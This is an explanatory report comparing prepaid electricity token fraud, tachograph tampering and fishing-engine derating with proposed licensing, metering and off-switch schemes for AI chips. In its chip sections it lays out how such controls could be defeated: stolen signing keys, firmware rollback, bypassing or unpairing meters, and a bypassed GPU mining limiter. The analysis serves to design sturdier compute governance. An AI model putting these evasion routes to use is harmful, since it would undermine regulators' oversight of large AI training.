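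Namibia recoded 314,084 of its 329,347 prepaid meters by the deadline, according to The Brief's *ECB completes 95% of Token Identifier rollout* (2025). The other 15,263, or 4.6%, missed it. Even the Pacific island of Niue had to reset its meters one by one, according to its government's *Update on prepay power meters*. Nobody appears to have published a worldwide total of missed meters. Namibia's rate applied to 70 million meters would give about 3 million, but one small country is a weak basis for a global estimate.

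The recoding also exposed customers whom Eskom calls "zero buyers". People who got electricity free had less reason to ask for the new codes than legal buyers, who needed them. Eskom found about 2.2 million customers who either bought tokens from illegal sellers or had tampered with their meters. That number equals 31% of the meters it recoded, although some of these customers' meters may not have been among them. Within the same financial year, Eskom reduced the number of zero buyers by almost 900,000.

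### How people obtained free electricity

The earliest South African meters failed because of faults in the meters themselves that had little to do with encryption, and customers often discovered these faults by accident. Ross Anderson and Johann Bezuidenhoudt described their experience with the meters in *On the Reliability of Electronic Payment Systems* (1996). In one model, a drop in the supply voltage set the credit to its maximum, because of a software fault that the manufacturer's tests had not covered. Customers noticed and exploited this. Anderson later wrote in his textbook *Security Engineering* that the manufacturer had to remove and reprogram about 100,000 meters. Another model kept too short a list of used tokens, so customers could use old ones again. Today's meters keep a longer list, which prevents this.

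Stolen vending machines caused a different kind of loss. In the early system, shops had offline machines that could produce valid tokens on their own. A stolen machine kept working, so the thief could sell "ghost" tokens for which Eskom received nothing. In 2008 Eskom moved to an online system in which only a central server creates tokens. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) quotes Eskom as saying that a seller should not be able to issue a token if its system cannot reach the server or authenticate itself to it.

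This protected Eskom against stolen shop machines, but it concentrated the risk in the central system. In December 2024 Eskom disclosed that people had used that system to generate illegal tokens in bulk. Its investigators found weak physical and digital access controls, and concluded that the fraud required collusion between Eskom staff and outsiders. Eskom depended on a single supplier for the system's hardware and software. That supplier also distributed tokens, which created a possible conflict of interest.

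Recoding a meter with a new key should have made every unused token for its old key worthless, but MyBroadband reported that the fraudsters had produced tokens for both the old and new keys. Eskom then looked for ways to block the 600-kilowatt-hour tokens already in circulation. It also restricted access to the server, suspended the staff involved, and handed the key management centre back to the STS Association, which manages the standard. Customers whose meters had accepted illegal tokens faced disconnection, penalties and criminal charges.

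By January 2026 Eskom had dismissed some of the staff and said that new vending fraud was down to "very low levels", according to SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026). But Mawson (2026), in *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*, reported in September that Eskom still could not say how many illegal tokens existed or how many customers had used them. South Africa's parliamentary committee on electricity had blamed this on weak controls in its *Committee on Electricity raises serious concerns over ongoing governance and financial challenges*. Mawson also reports that the compromised system served some municipalities, whereas Eskom says that municipalities run separate systems.

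Customers can also avoid the token system by wiring around the meter. The meter and its encryption remain intact, but the meter doesn't record the electricity that bypasses it. An illegal connection to the street cable also provides unrecorded electricity, even where no meter is installed.

Utilities look for this with an energy balance. They measure the electricity that enters a feeder (a line that supplies a district) or a transformer, and compare it with what the customers' meters record. Suppose a feeder delivers 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, the meters record 80,000, and engineers expect 6,000 to be lost as heat in the cables. The remaining 14,000 are unexplained. This gap shows that something is wrong in the district but not which house is responsible, so inspectors still have to visit. The comparison is less precise with older prepaid meters, because the utility knows only how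 many units customers bought, and some customers keep tokens for months before using them. Smart meters report actual consumption, so a utility can compare supply and consumption over the same hour.

Nationally, Eskom's distribution network lost 20.5 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in the year to March 2025. Eskom attributed 14.9 terawatt-hours of this to causes other than heat in the equipment, and estimated that this electricity had cost R7.2 billion (about $400 million) to produce. The following year, the loss from these other causes was 13.1 terawatt-hours, according to *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement* (McLeod, 2026). That electricity cost R6.6 billion to produce, but Eskom would have billed customers R29 billion for it.

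These totals combine bypassed meters, illegal connections, tampering, ghost tokens and billing errors. Eskom does not publish a separate figure for each, and its count of zero buyers does not distinguish people with illegal tokens from people who tampered with their meters. The causes can still be sorted by the part of the system that failed.

| Part that failed | South African example | Published size | Counterpart in a chip licence |
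|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No published case | No known loss | A forged signature |
| Issuing office | Stolen vending machines; bulk tokens from Eskom's server | Number of tokens unknown | Theft or misuse of the regulator's signing key |
| Meter design | Maximum credit after a drop in voltage | About 100,000 meters reprogrammed | A fault in the licensing firmware |
| Wiring | Bypassed meters and illegal connections | Part of the 14.9 terawatt-hours | Use of the chip that escapes the meter |

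Someone may have broken the encryption even though the first row lists no case. But thieves had easier options, so a regulator for AI chips would do well to focus its spending on preventing the other three kinds of attack.

### A licence for an AI chip

Petrie set out to design the simplest form of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver quickly, preferably as a firmware update to chips already sold. He estimated that a first working version would take about three months and a more robust one six months. He thought the task was probably simpler than building the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put into some of its graphics cards in 2021, because the licensing firmware would not have to recognise what the chip was calculating.

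The licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the identifier of the chip it is for, and its own identifier. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU.

When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then looks for a licence in its memory. The licence must pass four checks. The device identifier must match the chip, and the licence identifier must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance must be a reasonable number, because a negative value, for example, could cause an error. Finally, the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and performs no computation.

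If the licence is valid, the chip records the licence identifier in secure memory and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance. It then works normally until the allowance reaches zero, when it halts and checks for another licence. It can store several licences in advance so that an honest owner's work is not interrupted.

Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, already stops a machine from starting with unauthorised firmware. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of throttling. A mechanism that stops a chip in the middle of its work is harder to protect, because it has to compare the allowance with the meter repeatedly. Petrie suggests tying the comparison to operations that the chip must perform often and that are difficult to disable. Another proposed protection is to build thousands of licence-checking blocks into future chips.

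The design depends on three hardware features. The chip must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and it must block a return to older firmware that lacks the licensing code. It also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily change. Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's product documents that the H100 has all three, though the documents do not state how much of the secure memory is free.

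To block older firmware, the chip keeps a minimum version number that can only rise, and rejects any version below it. The regulator can ask for signed proof that the owner has raised the number. But if the manufacturer releases a faulty version, an owner who installed it and then stops updating can exploit the fault indefinitely. The early meters had the same problem, but the manufacturer could send people to replace the meters' software.

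### The token and the licence compared

The two codes have nearly the same parts.

| Purpose | Electricity token | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 16 bits, in tenths of a kilowatt-hour | Number of clock cycles |
| Limits the code to one device | Secret key of the meter | Device identifier in the file |
| Prevents reuse | Minute of issue, checked against a list | Licence identifier, which must exceed all earlier ones |
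| Proves who issued it | Encryption with a shared secret, plus a checksum | Digital signature |
| Delivery | 20 digits typed by hand | File |
| At zero | Switch cuts the supply | Chip halts |
| After a power cut | Credit remains | Rest of the licence is lost |

The signature is the chip's clearest advantage over the meter. A meter must contain the same secret that the vending server uses to make its tokens, so anyone who extracted it could produce credit for that meter. A chip needs only the regulator's public key, which can verify a licence but cannot create one. Electricity tokens cannot easily use signatures because customers type them in by hand, and a common 64-byte signature would add about 155 digits.

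The public key must still be safe from replacement. In Petrie's design, the key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer's signature protects. The manufacturer's signing key is therefore as valuable to an attacker as the regulator's, because an employee who could get altered firmware signed would not need a licence.

The chip's record is simpler than the meter's list because it stores only the highest licence number used. An owner who enters licence 12 before licence 11 therefore loses licence 11, but this matters little when software loads the files in order. A count of licences also grows far more slowly than a count of minutes, and 24 bits would cover more than 16 million licences for a single chip.

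The chip could run out of secure memory much sooner. If the owner can restore an earlier copy of the memory, the chip will accept an old licence again, even if a signature protects the record. To prevent this, Petrie prefers to record each licence in eFuses, tiny connections in the chip that can be changed only once. He estimates that a chip may have tens or hundreds of spare eFuses. If each licence uses one, a chip with 100 spare eFuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days. With 20, they would have to last at least three months.

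Another version stores no record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply to that request. An old reply would contain the wrong number. This prevents reuse without using up fuses, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

The difference in the last row of the table would annoy operators most. A household keeps its credit through a power cut, whereas an owner of Petrie's chip loses the rest of the current licence. In his example of a seven-day licence, a restart halfway through loses three and a half days of permitted use. Saving the total regularly, as a secure meter would, avoids most of this loss but requires memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

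### Intel On Demand

O'Gara and colleagues name Intel On Demand as the commercial precedent. Under this scheme, customers pay for codes that unlock functions in Xeon server processors. Intel developed it under the name Software Defined Silicon and introduced it in January 2023 with its fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors. The locked functions included circuits that speed up encryption, compression and data movement.

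According to the Linux documentation, the owner writes a certificate and then an activation code into permanent memory on the processor. The processor checks the code against the certificate, and the new function becomes fully active after a complete restart. The processor can also produce a certified record of use, which would let Intel charge by consumption.

Intel appears to have ended its On Demand programme without a formal announcement. In late 2025 it archived the programme's public software, and technology journalists concluded that it had abandoned the scheme. There are no public reports of customers defeating the codes. Intel more likely ended the programme because many buyers disliked paying again for circuits they already owned, but it has not confirmed this.

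On Demand is weak evidence about whether a FLOP cap could be enforced. Customers without a licence lost an optional function but kept a working server, so they had little to gain by breaking the licence check. A FLOP cap would repeatedly stop the whole processor throughout the chip's life.

### When cheating is worth more than free electricity

At the prices implied by McLeod's figures, an illegal 600-kilowatt-hour token costs Eskom about R1,300, or less than $100, and a household gains no more than that from it. In the earlier example of a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips, each chip would need 14 licences like Petrie's, or 448,000 in all. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computation alone would be worth about $140 million, and the finished model could be worth much more.

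A household needs to defeat only one meter, so a cheap trick with a piece of wire is enough, whereas a developer needs thousands of chips that work together reliably for months. Petrie therefore regards attacks that an owner can apply cheaply to thousands of chips as the main danger. Many owners may be unable to afford an attack that requires delicate work on every chip, though a state could.

A stolen signing key has no such cost per chip, because one key can produce all 448,000 licences and every chip will accept them. The Eskom fraud suggests that the people who run the issuing system are an easier target than the cryptography, and a government that wanted unlimited computation could offer an employee far more than a seller of ghost tokens could. Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which a later section discusses.

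An office for AI chips would be easier to defend than Eskom's vending system in one respect. Eskom serves millions of customers at all hours through banks, shops and cash machines, so its server must stay connected to many other systems. Most AI chips belong to a small number of large companies, so a regulator could sign their licences in batches on a computer with no network connection. The chipmaker's servers could then distribute the files, as Petrie suggests, without being able to create them. This arrangement would also avoid the overlap at Eskom, whose supplier was involved in both the vending system and the sale of tokens.

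The regulator would also need a way to recover if its signing key were stolen. Eskom could not recall tokens it had already issued, and an offline chip has no list of cancelled licences. Changing the regulator's public key would require a firmware update on every chip. Honest owners would install the update because they would need new licences, just as honest households entered the new codes for their meters. An owner with the stolen key could keep the old firmware and go on making licences.

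Eskom now reconciles its records every month to estimate how much vending fraud remains, and it uses data from smart meters to detect illegal tokens. A regulator could do something similar with attestations, which are statements about a chip's state that the chip signs with its own private key. Petrie would use them to confirm that owners had used their old licences before they received more. If the attestations also listed licence identifiers, the regulator could check these against its record of issued licences. A licence that appeared in a chip but not in the record would be evidence that someone had stolen the key used to sign licences. But a dishonest owner could withhold the attestation, so the regulator would have to treat a missing one as a warning.

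A chip regulator could also look for zero buyers. If it knew from sales records who owned each chip, it could list the chips for which nobody had requested a licence. Some would be in storage or broken, but others might be smuggled or running with the licence check disabled. Eskom had 2.2 million zero buyers to follow up and faced violent resistance in some places. In the year to March 2026, it missed its target of 800,000 new smart meters by 24%. The owners of a missing 32,000-chip cluster would be fewer and easier to identify. In a country that had expelled the inspectors, though, the list would reveal the problem but wouldn't help the regulator solve it.

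A regulator could also compare the power entering a data centre with the use recorded by its licensed chips, much as a utility checks a feeder. Both checks depend on a good estimate of legitimate losses, which in a data centre include the power used for cooling. The power drawn by a small number of hidden chips might fall within the error of that estimate, but that of tens of thousands would be much harder to explain as losses.

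### How long a licence should last

After a regulator stops issuing licences, an owner can keep using its chips until the existing ones run out. Short licences therefore make a cut-off faster and limit what a thief can do with stolen licence files. If the signing key itself is stolen, short licences do not limit the damage, because the thief can make new licences whenever the old ones expire.

The following figures are for the same 32,000 chips, in continuous use and with no licences in reserve.

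| Length of licence | Licences per year for the cluster | Most computation after a cut-off | Fuses per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.7 million | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,826 |
| 7 days | 1.7 million | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 261 |
| 30 days | 390,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 61 |
| 90 days | 130,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 21 |

With 90-day licences, the cluster could complete the entire run in the earlier example after the regulator had refused to renew. Even a 30-day licence would leave enough computation to pass the threshold in the EU AI Act three times over. A regulator that wanted to limit total computation would also have to give shorter licences to larger clusters.

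An owner who saved up licences could undo this. With four weekly licences in reserve, the cluster could run a few days longer than with a monthly one. Petrie proposes requiring owners to prove that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones. But an operator reasonably wants at least one in reserve, in case the regulator's office has a technical failure. With one spare, a cluster on weekly licences could run for up to two weeks after a cut-off.

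An ordinary computer could sign even daily licences for the whole cluster, which would average only one signature every three seconds. Approval is harder to speed up, and weekly renewal would be slow and expensive if officials had to examine the purpose of the work each time. They could instead approve a project for several months and let a computer issue short-term licences automatically until someone intervened. An intruder in the issuing system would then have more opportunities to obtain licences without a person noticing, which makes the regular comparison of records more important.

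Missed renewals would disrupt large training runs, because the chips usually work in step and many have to wait if one stops. If the share of chips that missed a renewal matched the share of meters that missed Namibia's key change, almost 1,500 of the 32,000 would halt. A spare licence would prevent most such interruptions. Another solution is a small overdraft that the chip subtracts from its next licence. British electricity suppliers have to offer prepayment customers similar emergency credit when their balance runs low. A chip could also slow down for a day before stopping, to give operators time to save their work.

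Air-gapped sites, which keep their computers physically separate from outside networks, cannot receive licences over the internet. Petrie points out that the owner of such a site can collect the device identifiers and send them to the regulator by email or through a website. Someone can then carry the licences into the building. If each licence takes up a kilobyte, a week's supply for 32,000 chips is about 32 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick.

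But the operator isolated the site to stop files from moving in and out. Every delivery gives an attacker a chance to bring in malicious software, and every attestation that leaves could carry secret information. A military laboratory might accept such an exchange once a quarter but not once a day. Requiring each chip to make a new request after every restart would be especially awkward there, because a power failure would leave the whole cluster idle until a courier returned with the replies.

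A regulator could allow these sites monthly or quarterly licences if they used smaller clusters. With 90-day licences, a site would have to stay below about 3,200 chips to keep the computation it could do after a cut-off under 10^25 FLOP. If a site had both a large cluster and long licences, the regulator would have to rely on inspectors to notice a violation, and the owner could finish the run before they did.

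## Keeping the meter attached to what it measures

A licence limits a chip only as long as the chip's work goes through the meter. An owner who bypasses the meter, like the households that wired around their prepaid meters, doesn't need to touch the counter. Regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in trucks and fishing vessels, where they want to measure a turning shaft that the owner can reach with ordinary tools. Inspectors in both fields have published how often they found cheating.

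### The truck tachograph

The EU limits truck drivers' hours because tired drivers cause crashes, and the tachograph is the main way to enforce the limits. A sensor in the gearbox sends electrical pulses as the shaft turns, and a recording unit behind the dashboard converts them into speed and distance. A wire and lead seal holds the sensor in place. If the pulses stop, the unit records the truck as parked and the driver as resting.

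In 1998 Anderson, in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, broke down 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences.

| Offence | Share of 854 convicted drivers | Share of 206 convicted operators |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the paper charts and other procedures | 68% | 71% |
| Tampering with the signal or power supply of an electronic tachograph | 23% | 18% |
| The same with an older mechanical tachograph | 2% | 3% |
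| Tampering with the recording unit | 5% | 7% |

Most offenders did not tamper with anything. Of the drivers who did, about four in five interfered with the recording unit's inputs and left the unit itself alone.

Convictions include only the offences that inspectors could prove. Just six involved hidden remote-controlled devices, although police intelligence suggested that the devices were becoming widespread. Informed people in Britain thought that 5% to 10% of drivers offended persistently and about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for certain operators, and close inspection found signs of past tampering on 20% to 40% of those operators' vehicles.

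Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold after tachographs changed from mechanical to electronic. Interfering with the old rotating cable tended to break something, whereas an electrical signal could disappear without leaving damage. Inspectors usually caught tampering by comparing the record with evidence from outside the truck. For example, a tachograph that showed 600 kilometres for a trip from Dundee to Southampton had to be wrong, because the distance is about 800.

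### Pairing the sensor with the recording unit

By 1998 there was general agreement that the cable needed cryptographic protection, but not on how to load the keys. Some of the fitters who would load the keys took bribes from truck operators. One supplier had proposed loading the same key into every sensor, which would have let anyone who extracted it imitate all of them. Anderson also examined a prototype that sent encrypted pulses to the tachograph but unprotected ones to the truck's speed limiter, so someone could still interfere with the limiter.

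Digital tachographs became compulsory in new EU trucks in 2006. A workshop pairs each sensor with one recording unit. Every sensor has its own key, which the unit can read only with a master key. The unit holds half of the master key, and the other half is on a smart card issued to approved workshops. When a technician inserts the card, the unit combines the halves, authenticates the sensor and establishes a new key with it for later messages. The sensor then sends ordinary pulses and an encrypted count of them, and the unit compares the two. If somebody swaps the sensor or changes the pulses in the cable, the unit detects and records the mismatch.

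Pairing shows that the signal comes from the right sensor and that nobody has altered it on the way, but not that the sensor is still responding to the shaft. In a British case from 2009, a tachograph recorded no driving at the moment its 40-tonne truck drove into a checkpoint, and the driver pleaded guilty to falsifying the data. Commercial Motor, the trade magazine that described the case, also reported that in early 2010 police found manipulated sensors on 30% of the foreign trucks they checked. Police chose these trucks rather than stopping them at random, so the share in the whole fleet was probably lower.

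The European Commission (2011) assessed the tachograph rules and described the system as still vulnerable to manipulation and fraud. It also found that the seals were a poor indicator of either. There appears to be no reliable published estimate of how common such tampering is across the European fleet.

The EU responded by adding measurements that do not depend on the gearbox. Since 2012 new tachographs have compared the sensor's signal with a second source of motion data. The "smart tachograph", compulsory in new trucks since June 2019, also records the truck's satellite position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Roadside inspectors can read some of its data, such as recent power cuts or conflicts between the motion signals, by radio from passing trucks and use it to decide which ones to stop.

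The hauliers' international association, IRU (2012), warned that the satellite receiver too would "prove vulnerable to manipulation" and asked for more effective penalties and better-targeted checks instead. Hauliers had a commercial interest in avoiding new equipment, but Anderson had heard a similar view from experienced enforcement officers, who thought enforcement priorities mattered more than the technology. In Britain at the time, the typical fine for falsifying a record was £200.

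### Engine power on fishing vessels

The EU limits the engine power of its fishing fleets because a vessel with a stronger engine can tow larger nets at higher speed. Each engine has a certificate that states its maximum continuous power. Some engines could produce more than the certificate allows, so the owner has them "derated". The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) describes this as changing the engine's parts or settings to reduce its power so that nobody can raise it again. The guidance recommends testing the engine before installation and then protecting the settings with seals or electronic locks.

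A seal on a setting is indirect protection, because it does not measure the engine's power. In 2019 consultants working for the European Commission took direct measurements on 68 vessels in 14 countries. As Siggins (2019) describes in *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*, the inspectors temporarily fitted strain gauges to the propeller shaft to measure its torque (turning force) and a meter to measure its speed. They then had the crew run the engine at maximum speed while steaming, and while fishing or pulling against a load.

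Power follows from the two measurements:

P = T × 2πn / 60

P is the power in kilowatts, T the torque in kilonewton-metres and n the number of revolutions per minute. A shaft that turns 150 times a minute with a torque of 20 kilonewton-metres transmits 314 kilowatts. If the gearbox passes on 97% of the engine's power, the engine is producing about 324 kilowatts. An engine certified for 221 kilowatts would then be 47% over its limit.

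The measured power exceeded the certified power in 51% of the inspections. In another 16% the inspectors found secondary signs of a violation, and in 35% they found none. (The published shares add up to 102%.) The sample was small and not entirely random, because the consultants had been asked to follow up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish vessel.

The true rate among the inspected vessels may have been higher than 51%, because some crews avoided a full test. On one Irish vessel, inspectors found evidence that somebody had tampered with the engine settings before they arrived, and the master refused to run the propeller above 72% of its pitch. The consultants suspected that local authorities had warned the owners too early. A second Irish vessel carried a seal that did not match the engine's reduced output. A vessel in France evaded inspection, and the consultants could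 not inspect any vessels in Greece despite several attempts. Authorities in Germany, Ireland and Scotland questioned whether their fishery inspectors had the legal power to do such tests.

The Commission then opened 15 "pre-infringement" dialogues with member states, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A law revised in 2023 requires continuous monitoring of engine power on high-risk vessels, but only from 10 January 2028, eight and a half years after the study.

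The problem has continued in at least one region, the Spanish Mediterranean, where the conservation group Oceana (2025) examined 50 vessels and found that 94% appeared to have more engine power than their certificates stated. Their certified power totaled 14,393 horsepower and their actual power 32,980, or 2.3 times as much, according to Oceanographic's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*.

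### Continuous monitoring at the shaft

The new monitors will do permanently what the consultants did for a day. According to the European Commission's *Technical specifications and guidance for the implementation of devices* (2025), the vessels that need one are mainly those that tow their nets, have more than 221 kilowatts of certified power, and are rated high-risk in a joint risk assessment. Trawlers and similar vessels with 120 to 221 kilowatts also need one if they fish in the Plaice Box, a protected area of the North Sea.

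Sensors on the shaft will measure torque and speed. The measuring system may have a systematic error of up to 1.25%, so that the overall error in engine power stays within 2.5%. The vessel must store the readings with their date and time, and officials must be able to read them on board without special software. The data must show directly whether the engine exceeded its certified power, when, for how long and by how much, but the monitor will not slow the engine.

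The shaft is a good place for a meter because nearly all the power that moves the vessel passes through it. An owner can alter an engine setting without changing the paperwork, but the extra power still has to reach the propeller. The signal from the sensors to the recorder remains a weak point, as it was in trucks. Manufacturers must therefore submit an assessment of how someone might tamper with the data as it is sent and processed, and describe their countermeasures.

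### Five places for a chip's meter

The nearest precedent on graphics cards is a limiter that NVIDIA introduced in May 2021 to halve the speed at which its GeForce cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum (Club386, *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080*). About a year later, the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on most of the cards (Cibean, *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*). Within weeks, it also recovered 90% of the speed on cards with a revised limiter (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

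Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add a guarantee processor to an accelerator, and a meter could sit in the same places.

| Place | What it can measure | How easily an owner could separate it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firmware and counters | Operations, clock cycles and memory traffic inside the chip | Hard to intercept, but relies on security hardware already on the chip | Months |
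| Added board component | Power and, with access to memory, some of the data | Easiest, unless a casing protects it | Shorter than for a new chip; no firm estimate |
| Network interface | Data sent between servers | Moderate: the owner needs another way to connect the servers | Shorter than for a new chip; no firm estimate |
| Interlock on the data path | All data entering and leaving the accelerator | Hard, if no other data path exists | Depends on whether it replaces an existing part |
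| The die (the silicon chip itself) | Anything the designers choose | Hardest | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Firmware is the quickest option because it uses existing parts. Petrie estimated that the licensing firmware described earlier would take three to six months. The signals it relies on stay inside the chip, where they are difficult to alter. But firmware depends on the chip's existing security features, and outside auditors would find it difficult to verify on a proprietary chip.

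A separate component on the board avoids some of these problems, because its designers can make it open to audit. It could measure an accelerator's power consumption from outside, as an early flexHEG prototype did. It could also plug into a spare expansion slot. NVIDIA's NVL72 server trays have eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and a device in one of them might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify these readings, since the data passes through several other components first. NVIDIA would also have to change its existing protection for confidential data, which blocks this kind of access.

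Retrofitting also creates a weakness in the supply chain, because an owner could divert some of the accelerators before anyone fits the meters. Diverting unmetered chips is harder when the meter is on the die, because the factory makes it with the rest of the chip.

The network interface connects a server to the cluster's network. A company other than the chipmaker may be able to replace it with a secure version, and it would be hard to run a large cluster without one. But a meter there would miss work that stays within one server. In many AI servers, neighbouring accelerators also exchange data through faster direct links that bypass the network interface.

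An interlock extends this idea to all the data that enters or leaves an accelerator. It resembles the monitor on a propeller shaft, because the accelerator's work is useless to its owner until the results come out. The regulator also does not have to trust the accelerator's own circuits, because the interlock counts the data directly. However, working out how many operations produced that data requires a further measurement or a check of the declared calculation. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network interface is a promising way to build an interlock, provided that the direct links also go through it. The interlock must also handle the traffic without slowing the accelerator.

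A meter on the die could count operations where they happen, and the owner could not simply unplug it. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. If chipmakers started in December 2026, metered chips would replace the older ones at the frontier between about the middle of 2030 and late 2034. The replacement would take longer if the total stock of computing power grew more slowly than it had been growing, because older chips would stay important for longer. A meter spread throughout the die would also be harder to audit and to adapt for another company's chips.

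All the options except the die and the firmware need something like the tachograph's pairing. The accelerator would not work unless it could authenticate its own meter, and the meter would sign its readings. A chipmaker could do the pairing in the factory, which would avoid the EU's dependence on thousands of workshops. However, technicians in a large cluster would regularly have to replace failed accelerators or meters and pair the new parts, so the regulator would need to control who could do this. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, mostly because of hardware faults. As with the truck, a correctly paired meter would also not prove that the accelerator had no other way to send out data.

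### Embedding the check in the arithmetic

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, so that an owner would have no single meter to bypass. Each block would do a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on its address. If a block stopped, the calculations that passed through it would go wrong.

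Each block has its own allowance and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip passes it to the regulator, probably through the owner.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
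5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block performs. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", because the chip stops unless somebody keeps approving its use. A regulator could not rely on sending an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown location, since the thief could disconnect or shield the chip.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the regulator would sign about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. With 128-bit nonces, the probability that a new nonce matched any of the earlier ones would be about 10^-25. The chip holds only the regulator's public key, as in the firmware scheme, but here the manufacturer builds the key permanently into the circuit.

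Most of a block's area goes to checking the signature. A compact circuit for this needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to find only one weak point, while the defender must protect them all. In Petrie's design, however, defeating one block gains the attacker almost nothing, because the others still stop the chip. The attacker must also avoid damaging the ordinary circuits that each block controls, which is harder if the designers place the security transistors right next to them.

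The more blocks a chip has, the harder it is to disable them all without damage. Suppose an attacker can disable a single block without damage 99.9% of the time. On a chip with only one block, the attacker would almost always succeed. With 10,000 blocks and independent attempts, the probability of ending up with a fully working chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Each success would yield only one chip, and the 90-day run in the earlier example needs 32,000.

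The attempts might not be independent, though. If all the blocks shared a design flaw, finding it could defeat them all, and so would a stolen signing key. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, some would replace random numbers with a permanent counter, and some would use a long secret, shared between the manufacturer and the regulator, instead of cryptography. He also recommends auditing the chip's layout to check that every path for data and calculations passes through several blocks. Otherwise an owner might be able to run work on a part of the chip that no block controls.

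It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. Petrie refers in one place to every block and in another to the majority. The number depends on how well a chip can work around faulty parts, which designers would need to test on a real layout.

Licensing would take more work than in the firmware scheme because each block would need its own licence. A cluster of 32,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 320 million licences for every renewal. With a 64-byte signature in each, the files would take up at least 20 gigabytes. Daily renewal would require about 3,700 signatures a second, compared with one every three seconds when each chip needs only one licence. Modern computers can sign that fast, but delivering the licences to an isolated site would be harder.

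Petrie set out to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. He mainly wants the design to withstand a secret project outside government with a budget of about $1 billion, and his more ambitious aim is to resist a state that attacks the chips openly. Nobody has built a chip with these blocks or tested one against such an attacker, and the lead time for changing the die applies here too.

### Watching the cluster's network traffic

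A second measuring device outside the chip could reveal that an owner had detached or disabled the chip's meter, just as a truck's delivery papers could contradict its tachograph. The second device is most useful if different people install it in a different place, so that one act of tampering does not affect both.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. A "Secure Gateway Device" hashes all the data entering and leaving and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data. The inspectors later select some of the hashes, and the owner must submit the matching data to a protected facility, where computers can check it against the work the owner declared without showing it to the inspectors.

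The inspectors do not have to check everything. If a share p of the records is false and they check k records at random, they find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Making 3,200 checks gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of how much traffic the cluster handles.

The main difficulty is that neither side trusts equipment made by the other. The owner fears that the device might leak trade secrets to the inspectors, and the inspectors fear that the owner might hide data in the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues solve the owner's problem with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that the owner can see exactly what the inspectors receive. To address the inspectors' concern, the device rewrites the parts of each message where an owner could hide information and changes the timing of the messages.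 Both sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs, so that neither can choose them. Unlike a guarantee processor, this design does not depend on a processor that both sides trust.

The network taps are meant to stop the owner from getting the results of a secret calculation out of the building through the monitored cables. They cannot stop the calculation itself, and they do not count operations. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to work out how to repeat the declared work exactly, find undeclared clusters and guard the site. Their device is only a design, although they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

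The design assumes that all traffic goes through the taps. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) concludes that inspectors could probably ensure this in a guarded facility if the owner feared being caught, with equipment costing less than 1% of the cluster's price. They would not have to block every leak, because moving a 70-billion-parameter model stored as 8-bit numbers at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. The conclusion rests on three weeks of research, with no test in a real data centre, and does not apply if the owner has expelled the inspectors.

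### Comparing the count with the power bill

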